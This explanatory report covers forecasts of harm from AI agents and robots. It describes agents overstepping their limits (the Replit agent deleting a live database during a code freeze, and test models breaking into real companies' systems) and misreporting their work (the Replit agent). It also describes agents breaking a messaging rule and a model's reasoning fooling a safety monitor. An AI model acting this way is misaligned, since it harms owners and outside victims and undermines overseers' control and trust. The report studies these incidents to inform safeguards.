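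Refusals learned in chat appear to carry over only partly to agents, since models with their usual safety training have still carried out attacks.

### The Replit deletion and the Agent Incident Registry

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a business community for software founders. The user had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent then misreported what it had done. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) traces the deletion to an ordinary hazard, a database shared between the agent's development work and the live site.

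Kumar and colleagues' registry has 487 records of events that became public from 2022 to early September 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. Many describe cases in which nobody had attacked the agent and the user wanted nothing harmful. A successful demonstration on a live product usually doesn't count as realised harm.

| Kind of event | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
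| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| No-adversary failure | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported by researchers or the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

No-adversary failures make up 87 of the 184 harmful records, or 47%. That overstates their share among the kind of agents discussed here, because 44 of the 92 no-adversary failures involved systems that were not generative AI, nearly all of them physical machines. Among generative systems in which the agent itself acted, there are 38 no-adversary failures, 34 of them harmful, and 56 attacks or attempts, 44 of them harmful. No-adversary failures account for 42% of the harmful records in this group.

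Wang and colleagues found a much larger share of incidents with no attacker, 62 of the 72 eligible incidents that caused harm in the wild. They collected reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026, checked them against the most detailed sources available, and had to correct 76 of their 253 records. For example, one headline attributed the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television show to an AI agent, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed it to human error.

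In 62 of the 72 incidents, agents working for honest users did harm without an attacker's help. The count excludes incidents in which the agent's owner was malicious, such as the crimes in Anthropic's reports, so it can't show that accidents are more common than misuse.

The gap between tests and real incidents is clearer. Researchers had demonstrated 89 attacks on released agents, 76 of which were prompt injections, but prompt injections made up only two of the 72 real incidents that caused harm. Like the researchers who spent years detecting fake videos of politicians, many people studying agents had concentrated on one vivid threat. However, prompt injection may be rare in practice partly because developers prepared for it, and it may be undercounted because data theft is easier to miss than a deleted database.

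### Rebuilding the accidents

An incident report usually explains what went wrong, but the explanation may be mistaken. Wang and colleagues tested such explanations by rebuilding incidents offline. Each replication had two versions that differed only in the hazard that the report blamed. In the Replit case, the tests that an agent would normally run after fixing a bug used the live database in one version and a temporary database in the other. The researchers then measured:

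effect of the hazard = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with a hazard (17.9%) and in 1 of 549 without one (0.2%), so the hazard raised the harm rate by 17.7 percentage points. Five current models from four companies caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with a hazard. In the Replit replication, the models wiped the live records in about half the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 without it.

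These percentages don't apply to everyday use, because every replication exposes the agent to a hazard. The five models repeated the harm in 57 of the 108 replications, and the total reached 96 only after the researchers tried older models and adjusted some of the replications. Current models probably no longer make some of the original mistakes.

The experiments also suggest which safeguards would work. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm at 83% to 98%. The models caused no harm when they had to get the user's confirmation. Defences against prompt injection look for an attacker's hidden instructions, which are absent in an accident.

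The one form of attack that remained dangerous was giving the agent a malicious or altered tool. In replications that did this, the models caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions, far more than in the replications without an attacker. Preparing agents only for accidents would therefore be a mistake, as testing only for attacks was in 2024.

### Counts without a denominator

The registry can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody has a denominator for it, such as the number of tasks that agents attempted. Agents may have completed millions of tasks safely for every deleted database, or only thousands. Kumar and colleagues also note that companies seldom report a safeguard that worked. The records also vary in scale, since one record can cover a campaign with thousands of victims or a single lost database.

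Comparisons within the registry can also mislead. Among generative systems in which the agent acted, 54% of the records for fully autonomous agents involved realised harm, compared with 8% for assistants that mainly respond to a user. This difference may reflect what researchers chose to test rather than the danger of autonomy. Vulnerabilities and demonstrations, which almost never involve a real victim, make up 76 of the 83 assistant records but only 26 of the 59 records for fully autonomous agents.

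One independent research site supplied 75 of these records, none with realised harm. Excluding that site raises the share with realised harm across all levels of autonomy from 24% to 31%, so the figure depends partly on which sources are included.

Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives them a commercial reason to argue that existing tests miss something. They also decided what went into the registry and how to label it. Wang and colleagues, at Texas A&M University, found a similar gap using a different collection, which makes the finding more credible. But the two collections probably draw on many of the same news stories, so they are not fully independent.

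### Safety tests that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability. As Wang and colleagues recount, the evaluator METR later found that agents with an impossible task had looked for a way to cheat and noticed other agents working nearby. With no outsider directing them, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that one agent had set up, and 700 joined the attack.

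Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The company found a fourth incident in August and described it on 9 September. In all four, the models had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's computer. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected, and their instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits.

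| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Not yet studied in depth; it had been unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like the fictional target's, took data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | Kept describing the internet as a simulation |
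| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's systems | Stopped once it concluded that they were real |

Anthropic at first called these closer to operational failures than to failures of *alignment*, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend, because the models had received false information and such tests often include realistic details. By September, it instead blamed recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

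Mythos 5 provided the clearest evidence. Early on, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks correctly gave the year as 2026. Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript, adding stronger hints that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

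The later explanation seems better to me. A company investigating its own product has little reason to replace a flattering account with a less flattering one, and the new account is based on experiments instead of a first reading. The operational error still mattered, since Anthropic thinks none of this would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a UK AI Security Institute test, after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

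In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that they were in a simulation. This time they were, so the result may not predict what they would do to real systems. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

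These tests were far from ordinary use, because Anthropic had told the models to break into something and had removed the safeguards it adds to released products. It considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. Even so, a forecaster who considered only who might misuse Claude would have missed all four incidents, because the users were safety testers who did not want to harm anyone. The forecaster would also have been wrong about timing, because these harms came from tests that Anthropic runs before release, while misuse forecasts normally cover the period after the public gets access.

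### Older precedents for accidents

Someone could reply that agents did follow an earlier pattern, but forecasters looked at the wrong one. Agents operate computers, whereas media generators make content, so the long record of software failures might be a better precedent. Engineers were accidentally deleting live databases well before they used AI agents, and they knew the remedies: separating test data from live data, keeping backups, and requiring confirmation before anything irreversible.

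The harm at Replit came largely from giving a program access to valuable data with no barrier in front of a destructive command, a cause that is the same whether a script or a language model issues the command. The remedy Wang and colleagues advise, keeping live credentials out of an agent's reach, is also what a cautious engineer would have done 20 years ago. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, applies the same reasoning to the test incidents. McKerchar regards OpenAI's case as more a failure of containment than a story about an attacker, and draws the same lessons from Anthropic's.

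Software failures are a weaker precedent for how an agent comes to issue the command. A conventional script normally does the same thing each time, but the models in the Replit replication wiped the database in some sessions and spared it in others. Engineers can also rely on a script to follow a rule in its code, whereas an agent may break a rule in its instructions. In a replication of the Hugging Face incident, 39 of 50 agents that lacked a key they needed posted on a shared message board despite a rule against messaging other agents. Unlike ordinary software bugs, agents can also produce persuasive justifications for harmful actions. When Anthropic tested some of its newer monitoring software on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that no real harm was taking place.

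Self-driving cars are closer to AI agents in this respect, because they interpret their surroundings and choose what to do. Years before agents became common, the cars' record of unintended crashes suggested that agents could fail without an adversary. The record was also useful for predicting who could respond. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found signs of trouble, much as Uber had suspended its cars. However, no company could do this for agents that run on other people's copies of an open-weight model.

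Self-driving cars were a poorer guide to the variety of accidents agents would cause. A car can only drive, but an agent might empty a mailbox, send cryptocurrency to the wrong person or publish a company's private screenshots, depending on which accounts its user has connected. A list of those accounts would therefore have been more useful to a forecaster than a history of car crashes.

Hallucination, already a prominent failure of text generators, was also a warning about agents. A chatbot's false statements usually reached a person who could check them, but an agent could act on its own false statements and delete a database or attack a real company. Forecasters who studied only the misuse of chatbots excluded this evidence from the start.

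These precedents are easier to pick now than they were in 2023, but a forecaster could have found them then by asking what an agent would be able to change and what had gone wrong when people gave other machines similar control. Asking who might misuse an agent leads to different safeguards. A filter for malicious requests may stop an extortionist, but it would have allowed the Replit user's request, which was legitimate.

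## Robots: competing precedents and a short record

An AI agent that controls a robot can injure someone as well as delete a database. Factory robots traditionally repeat movements that an engineer programmed in advance, often behind a fence. A language model lets people give a robot a task in ordinary words instead. In SayCan, a method that Google researchers published in 2022, engineers list the actions the robot knows, such as "find an apple" or "go to the table". The language model estimates how much each action would help with the request, a second model estimates whether the robot can manage it, and the robot takes the action with the highest score:

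score = chance that the action helps × chance that the robot succeeds at it

Suppose someone asks for an apple that is in another room. "Pick up the apple" might score 0.6 for helping but 0.1 for success, which multiply to 0.06. "Go to the table" might score 0.3 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.27, so the robot walks to the table first and then scores the list again. Neither number measures whether the action could hurt anybody, so engineers must add a separate check for that. Newer models, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, also take in camera images and can produce the movements themselves.

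### Robots at work and on show

Humanoid robots are selling quickly, but few do useful work. Makers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to a count by the market researcher Counterpoint cited in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the third quarter's growth. In *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, Sellers (2026) reported in October that most of the machines were still in laboratories and showrooms.

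The founder of the robotics company LinkerBot estimated that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025, but that only a few thousand were working. Buyers wanted most of the rest for entertainment, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Agility Robotics, which has sold humanoids commercially for longer than its rivals, had revenue of $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and three robots at its best-known customer. The logistics company GXO may take up to 1,000 robots from Apptronik over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

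Even these figures overstate how many robots a language model directs, because many humanoids replay rehearsed movements or follow a remote control. Humanoids have done so few hours of real work that a lack of recorded injuries would be weak evidence of their safety. Entertainment robots may also be more relevant to misuse than warehouse robots, because they spend their time among strangers.

### Misuse outside research

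Police in Cologne suspect two teenagers of using a 120-centimetre humanoid robot to grope a 16-year-old girl on the night of 10 October 2026, while filming and streaming the incident online. According to ABC News' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026), officers found the robot in the boot of a car and seized it along with the suspects' phones. Neither suspect had been charged at that point, and a police spokesman called the case "new territory for us".

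If the police account is right, this was deliberate misuse with a real victim, but it may have had nothing to do with AI. Investigators were checking whether someone had programmed the movements beforehand or steered the robot live. In either case, a person would have chosen what the robot did. The investigators still didn't know the next day, according to CBS News' *Robot allegedly used to grope teen girl seized by German police* (2026).

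In January 2025 OpenAI cut off a developer who had connected its speech model to a motorised rifle and posted videos of the rifle aiming and firing on spoken commands. No one is known to have been hurt. Researchers have also got robots run by language models to accept commands the models were supposed to refuse. These cases are demonstrations, and there is still no well-documented case outside research in which somebody used a language model to make a robot hurt a person.

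### Four precedents

Robots have so little history of their own that predicting their harms raises the reference class problem again. Chatbots, software agents, drones and self-driving cars are all plausible precedents, and they point to different harms.

Experience with chatbots suggests that people will ask robots for help with harmful or illegal things. People could do this with chatbots because a chatbot takes requests in plain language from almost anyone and can't verify why they want the answer. The same is true of a robot with a language model. But chatbot misuse became so common because text costs almost nothing to produce and send, which lets a spammer reach a million people overnight. Robots don't share this feature, since a robot can only harass the people near it.

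Judging by software agents, robots are likely to cause accidents during legitimate work. The Replit accident happened because an agent had unguarded access to something valuable, and a robot that can reach a hot stove or lift a patient poses the same risk. The best remedy for agents, asking the user to confirm, works poorly for robots because they adjust their movements many times a second and no user could approve each adjustment. Some injuries are also permanent, whereas a company can restore a database from a backup.

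Drones are the main precedent for physical attacks. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from modified hobby drones in Iraq in 2016 and 2017, and smugglers use drones to fly drugs and telephones into prisons. Drones suit these uses because they are cheap, can fly over walls and let the operator stay far away. Someone could also steer a humanoid robot from far away, but it is slow and conspicuous and can't fly over walls. Most of this drone misuse needed no AI, so a filter on a language model would not have prevented it.

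The record of self-driving cars suggests that robots may injure bystanders even when nobody is attacking the system. Cars caused such injuries because they were heavy machines that moved among people and sometimes misjudged their surroundings. Robots pose the same problem at lower speed and weight. The incident registry compiled by Kumar and colleagues gives some support for this worry, since 43 of its 44 records of non-generative physical systems involve realised harm. Cars are also designed to avoid touching anyone, whereas a robot that helps a patient out of bed has to touch them, so its software must distinguish a helpful grip from a crushing one. Robots can also be harder to stop safely than cars, which can brake, because a walking robot that loses power may fall on the person next to it.

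The choice of precedent changes the forecast considerably:

| Precedent | Harm to expect first | Who suffers it | What limits the scale | First safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Robots obeying harmful requests | Whoever the user chooses | Number of users | Refusing such requests |
| Software agents | Damage during ordinary tasks | Usually the owner | What the robot can reach | Keeping it away from anything irreplaceable |
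| Drones | Spying, smuggling and attacks | Chosen targets | Price, range and carrying capacity | Registering owners |
| Self-driving cars | Collisions and crushing | Bystanders and co-workers | Hours spent near people | Force limits and compulsory accident reports |

The forecast of robot accidents has the best support, because agents and cars are both precedents for it and robots share the causes. The driverless-vehicle attacks that the UCL workshop expected have not clearly happened, which is another reason to expect accidents before attacks.

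None of the four pointed clearly to what police say happened in Cologne. Image and voice generators came closer, since people had already used them to humiliate classmates and strangers and to shock an audience. A forecaster who looked only at other machines would probably not have considered that people might use a robot to humiliate a girl for viewers online. This is only one case, though, and a baseline forecaster could also have expected sexual harassment to continue with new tools.

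### Price, copies and evidence

Price probably limits pranks and harassment more than it limits accidents. Agility has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, or $300,000 each, though that may include software and support. Few people would spend that much to annoy strangers in the street. But in July 2025 the Chinese company Unitree launched a small humanoid for about $6,000, which a well-paid hobbyist or a group of friends could afford. Image abuse spread when tools became cheap and easy to use, so a forecaster should watch the price of the cheapest robot that can walk through a crowd more closely than the average price.

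Robots also can't multiply as images do. Grok's account posted over 100 times as many images in nine days as makers shipped humanoids in nine months. Misuse by individual owners should therefore grow more slowly with robots than with images.

A fault in shared software is different because it can affect every robot at once. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes how a researcher gained access to 13 million conversations across what appeared to be one maker's entire active fleet. This doesn't show that a criminal had used the weakness. Still, a forecaster who counted only the robots an attacker could afford to buy would have overlooked that the attacker might take over other people's robots.

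Investigators can trace a robot more easily than a deepfake because a robot has an owner and a manufacturer, and it has to be present to touch anyone. The Cologne police had the robot and the phones soon after the incident, whereas the person who made a fake image may be using an anonymous account in another country. This advantage would largely disappear if someone hijacked a stranger's robot over the internet.

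### Testing a robot's judgement before release

Google DeepMind has tested whether its models can recognise dangerous situations. Collision avoidance can stop an arm from hitting someone, but it won't stop a robot from putting a soft toy on a hot stove. Knowing not to do that requires what the researchers call *semantic safety*, an understanding of what objects and actions mean for people. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes questions about pictures and written scenarios, some of which came from a US database of injuries treated in hospital emergency departments. The score is simple:

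alignment = judgements that match people's judgements / all judgements

The robotics model scored about as well as the general model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. This suggests adapting Gemini for robots had not weakened its judgement, but the researchers had trained the robotics model on questions of this type, so it would be expected to do well.

Existing emergency department records are a sensible place to look for precedents for harms from home robots. These robots will handle knives, ladders and cleaning fluids, which have long injured people. A forecaster can use the records without deciding whether a robot is more like a chatbot or a car.

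Sermanet and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, used the same collection of questions, ASIMOV, to test "constitutions", written rules that a model consults before it judges an action. They also had software revise the rules automatically. For one machine-written constitution, this raised agreement with people's judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. That is a large improvement, but the model still disagreed with people on almost one judgement in five.

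Later in 2025, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced a second version of the test with more injury scenarios, AI-generated videos and questions about a robot's physical limits. The test's questions all assess judgement, and a model that answers correctly about a hot stove may still get the stove's location wrong. The paper also describes layers of safeguards, with policies against hate speech and sexual content taken from the Gemini chatbot and separate systems for handling collisions. The developers evidently considered chatbot safeguards an adequate precedent for a robot's speech but not for its movement.

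In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) were more concerned with malicious or careless users. Without using a physical robot, they told four chatbots available in December 2023 that a model was controlling a robot with arms and a camera, and asked them to assess 31 harmful tasks, such as blackmail and theft. The chatbots rated each task once for difficulty alone and once for both difficulty and acceptability.

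| Chatbot | Harmful tasks called acceptable | Harmful tasks called feasible | Impossible tasks called feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 | 6 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The last column covers only four tasks, such as identifying criminals by their appearance, but counts failures in both versions. Azeem and colleagues considered a model unsafe for general use on a robot if it had a single failure in any column, much as engineers would ground an aircraft after one critical part failed.

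The first column provides the most convincing evidence. A chatbot calling a harmful task feasible is weaker evidence, because saying that a theft is physically possible isn't agreeing to commit it, and one version gave the chatbot no place to object. The chatbots stopped more of the harmful tasks when the prompt also asked whether the task was acceptable, so a robot's software should probably ask about acceptability every time.

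The chatbots often rejected a crime when it was named but not when it was described. All four rejected "sexual predation", yet ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. This matters more for robots than for chatbots because people give robots tasks as physical steps. All four also agreed to move people's mobility aids out of reach. The prompt didn't mention permission, so they may have treated this as tidying up, but it would still strand someone who needs a wheelchair.

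In a separate experiment, Azeem and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and a smaller model, Mistral 7B, complete sentences that a robot might use to make decisions. In one, an office cleaning robot predicted how clean a person's room would be. GPT-3.5 expected a dirty room when the occupant was a "Gypsy" but not when the occupant was "Romani", though both words refer to the same people. Chatbots' record of stereotyping was a good precedent here because the robot would rely on the same associations. The models are now about three years old, so we can use these results to decide what to test for, but not to predict how current robots would behave.

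### What machinery law already requires

The European Union had compulsory safety requirements for machines long before language models could direct them. A new Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* explains that a machine must be safe when people use it as intended and under other conditions the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Before selling the machine, the manufacturer must document the design, assess whether it meets the requirements and attach the CE mark. For machinery in the high-risk categories, an outside body must take part in the assessment.

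Germany's federal institute for occupational safety (BAuA) says in *The new European Machinery Regulation* that the older rules did not adequately cover AI-driven and autonomous machines. Maintworld's *Machinery Regulation 2027* lists new cybersecurity requirements and a duty to keep software updates traceable for five years. A substantial modification may also require certifying the machine again, whereas people who fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pornography faced no similar requirement.

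The rules on AI may have a gap because they focus on AI that performs a safety function, such as a vision system that detects people. A language model that selects which object a robot picks up may not count, even though a bad choice could hurt someone. The manufacturer would still have to make the whole machine safe, but might not need an outside body to examine the model.

The EU is also moving the detailed requirements for such AI from the AI Act, its general law on AI, to the Machinery Regulation. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 removed machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk duties. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the European Commission must write equivalent duties into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, these include the AI Act's provisions on keeping logs, monitoring products after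 sale and reporting serious incidents. The incident reports could eventually provide an accident record for robots like the one California has for self-driving cars.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects to the change because workers can be seriously injured or killed if safety-critical AI fails. Concern about what the replacement duties will contain is reasonable, since nobody can judge them until the Commission writes them. The delay is a weaker argument against the change, because the AI Act's own duties for AI built into products don't start until August 2028 either. Meanwhile, the general safety requirements for machines still apply.

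Some safeguards for robots therefore need less support from media precedents than safeguards for generators did. When OpenAI restricted DALL-E 2 or withheld Voice Engine, it had to rely largely on forecasts of misuse. A robot maker has to prevent crushing and collisions regardless of whether people have misused image generators. Machinery law helps less when a robot works as designed and its owner uses it to harass someone. A maker deciding whether to limit remote control in crowds, or to make the robot refuse certain gestures towards strangers, would learn more from Grok and the nudification apps than from the rules for industrial robot arms.

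## When precedent justifies safeguards before release

Unlike robot makers, who must comply with machinery law, developers of image, voice and video generators have mostly had to decide for themselves whether a harm from an earlier modality justified a *pre-release safeguard*, meaning a restriction or protection in place before the public can use a system. Besides withholding the model, a developer can ask for proof of consent, refuse photographs of strangers or report incidents to a regulator. Some of these measures are much more burdensome than others.

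The argument for acting early on the strength of a precedent has five premises:

1. People used an earlier kind of system to cause a serious harm.
2. The new system shares the features that made the harm possible.
3. If the developer waits for the harm to appear, people will suffer serious harm before a fix works.
4. The safeguard would reduce that harm.
5. The safeguard's cost is proportionate to the harm it would prevent.

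If any of these is false, the precedent doesn't justify the safeguard, though something else might.

### Past harms and shared causes

Sexual deepfakes had a long record of victims, but forecasts that deepfakes would disrupt elections were never based on past harm. A developer who restricted a video generator to protect elections was therefore relying on other people's forecasts.

If we require safeguards only after a harm has occurred, we seem to be defenceless against new kinds of harm. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine missions before it broke up in 1986. Those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, point out that we don't need to see a nuclear weapon explode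 to predict that it would do extensive damage.

Theory or testing can take the place of a precedent. In 2021 two researchers changed MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, to seek out toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In a few hours it listed more than 40,000, and predicted that some would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, treat this as a good reason to restrict access to such models, although nobody had been poisoned. But developers cannot use theory or laboratory tests to predict how many people will want to make fake nude images of a classmate. When the danger depends mainly on what people choose to do, their past behaviour is usually the best evidence.

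The requirement for shared causes rules out many tempting comparisons, such as using face-swaps to predict sexual abuse with voice cloners.

A harder problem is that new systems combine modalities, and some harms come from the combination. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the caption "these smell bad", which is harmless under a picture of a skunk but may be harassment under one of a group of people. A filter that checked the words and the picture separately could pass both. Real footage of a routine military exercise becomes misinformation when someone adds invented audio about an invasion.

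Rauh and colleagues found that every broad type of risk from multimodal systems was already known from text generators, but could take different forms. A developer can therefore use precedent to decide what to test for, but still has to test the whole system. Yet of more than 200 safety evaluations published up to December 2023, the vast majority assessed only text.

### What it costs to wait

Waiting for a harm to appear before adding safeguards sometimes does little damage. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2 to write 1,001 responses to Idaho's request for comments on Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. Officials took the responses seriously until the student told them how they were written. Anderljung and Hazell report that the US government's website for public comments later added tests to keep out automated submissions, partly because of this case. The harm was small and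 easy to undo, since officials could discard the comments.

With Grok, waiting was expensive, because users had made well over a million sexualised images of women before X imposed a broad restriction.

A safeguard added after release only prevents new images, even if it is better designed. It doesn't retrieve the ones that classmates have already saved to their phones, and if the developer has released the weights, it won't reach existing copies of the model. A company can reply that it runs its own service, will notice abuse quickly, and will design a better safeguard once it knows what people are doing. OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 supports this reply, because its early limits on text length had little effect.

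Bommasani and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report on AI safety. Precautions based on limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent. The dilemma is most serious for harms that are hard to reverse and for models that nobody can recall.

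### Abusers who go elsewhere

A safeguard can work as intended and still prevent very little harm. When OpenAI withheld Voice Engine, a determined fraudster could still use another company's voice cloner. This is why *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that any warning about open-weight models should address marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond existing technology.

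The test by Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. The analyst describes who would misuse the model and how, the existing risk, and the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. Those studies hadn't shown an increase in risk, though their warnings could still be right.

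Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had other tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for non-consensual intimate imagery. People had made such pictures with Photoshop for years, but someone could now fine-tune an open model on a particular woman's face and share the model with people who had no skill.

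A new tool can make an old abuse much more common, so the existence of older tools is a weaker objection to safeguards than it looks. But the same example also counts against some later safeguards because, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, people will keep misusing models that are already public even if future ones have robust protections.

The cybersecurity judgement dates from February 2024 and depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools. Criminals and spies have since used AI agents for much of the work of breaking into networks. Those agents mostly ran on a hosted model, so the attacks don't directly refute a judgement about open models, but the test should be repeated before anyone relies on that judgement now. The test also leaves out a model's benefits and can't account for risks that nobody has thought of.

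### Honest users who lose out

Most safeguards also get in the way of people who mean no harm. In 2023 Anderljung and Hazell found that DALL-E 2 refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. They call this problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and suggest multiplying two ratios to assess it:

value ratio = harm from all misuse / value of all legitimate use

targetedness ratio = share of the harm prevented / share of the legitimate value lost

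(One sentence in their paper inverts the second ratio, but their formula has it as written here.) If the product is greater than 1, the safeguard prevents enough harm to outweigh the lost use.

An early OpenAI detector shows how demanding this can be. It correctly flagged 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. If a company's misuse filter had the same error rates and blocked everything it flagged, its targetedness ratio would be 26/9, or about 2.9. The filter would then be worthwhile only if misuse did at least 35% as much harm as legitimate use did good. Few general-purpose products are likely to be that harmful, but a nudification app easily is because it has almost no legitimate use.

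Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act after misuse, by removing harmful content or punishing the person who made it, when more is known about what that person did. They think restrictions on what a system can do, or who can use it, are most likely to be justified when those measures don't work well enough, the potential harm is large, and the restrictions can be aimed narrowly at misuse.

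A company under public pressure may set its image filters too strictly, because refusing a harmless request leaves no victim for a journalist to interview. Companies can reduce this problem by choosing safeguards that block less. For example, honest users lose very little when a company marks each picture so that investigators can trace it.

### A decision rule

The last four premises can be combined in a simple rule. Act before release if

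p × r × L > c

Here p is the chance that the harm will occur, r is the fraction of it that the safeguard would prevent, L is the harm people would suffer before a later fix worked, and c is the burden of the safeguard, including lost benefits to honest users. L and c must be in the same units. The rule resembles one from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. The American judge Learned Hand held that an owner's duty to take a precaution depends on whether the burden of the precaution is less than the probability of an accident times the resulting loss.

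Suppose a company is about to release a video generator that can animate a photograph, and is considering whether to check that the person in the photograph has consented. Take L = 10, r = 0.5 and c = 2 as illustrative values. The company should add the check if p is greater than 2 / (0.5 × 10), or 0.4.

Precedent matters because it can change p. Imagine 100 earlier products, 10 of which people used for serious sexual abuse. A forecaster who knew nothing else would put p at 0.1. Suppose 15 of the 100 accepted photographs of strangers and had no working filter, and these 15 included 9 of the 10 products used for abuse. If the new generator has the same two features, p rises to 9/15, or 0.6, well above the threshold. A feature that was equally common among the 10 products used for abuse and the other 90, such as a monthly subscription, would have left p at 0.1.

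The result is easy to reverse, even with a close precedent:

| Situation | p | r | L | c | p × r × L | Act before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No close precedent | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | No |
| Close precedent | 0.6 | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Close precedent, weak safeguard | 0.6 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 1.2 | No |
| Close precedent, 70% of blocked abusers switch to a rival | 0.6 | 0.15 | 10 | 2 | 0.9 | No |
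| Close precedent, quick fix available | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.9 | No |
| No close precedent, very cheap safeguard | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Yes |

If most abusers would switch to a rival product, the check wouldn't be justified even if the harm were certain, because p × r × L could be at most 1.5. The last row may be the most useful in practice, because it shows that a developer with no good precedent can still have reason to take a precaution that costs almost nothing.

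L is probably the hardest number to estimate, since earlier modalities have been a poor guide to the scale of harm. For example, suppose there is a nine in ten chance that the harm would be 2 and a one in ten chance that it would be 82. The average is 10, as before. But a forecaster who had seen only a few ordinary cases would probably use L = 2, get 0.6 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.6, and decide against the check.

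This is the Lucretius problem again, and Carpenter and colleagues propose a remedy from terrorism insurance. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta, specifying the street corner and wind direction. No such attack has ever happened. For AI, Carpenter and colleagues would have one group write equally detailed scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, though the estimates would still be rough.

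The rule also doesn't specify who should apply it. A company bears much of c through lost sales and delays, whereas most of L may fall on people who have never used its product. A company that counted only its own losses would therefore add too few safeguards, which is one reason to have laws about them.

### How much evidence to demand

Lawmakers can accept this rule and still disagree about what to do when nobody knows p. Casper and colleagues describe politicians, investors and researchers who want strong evidence before governments restrict AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the largest AI models in 2024, arguing that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado wanted to keep existing rules until people understood the marginal risks.

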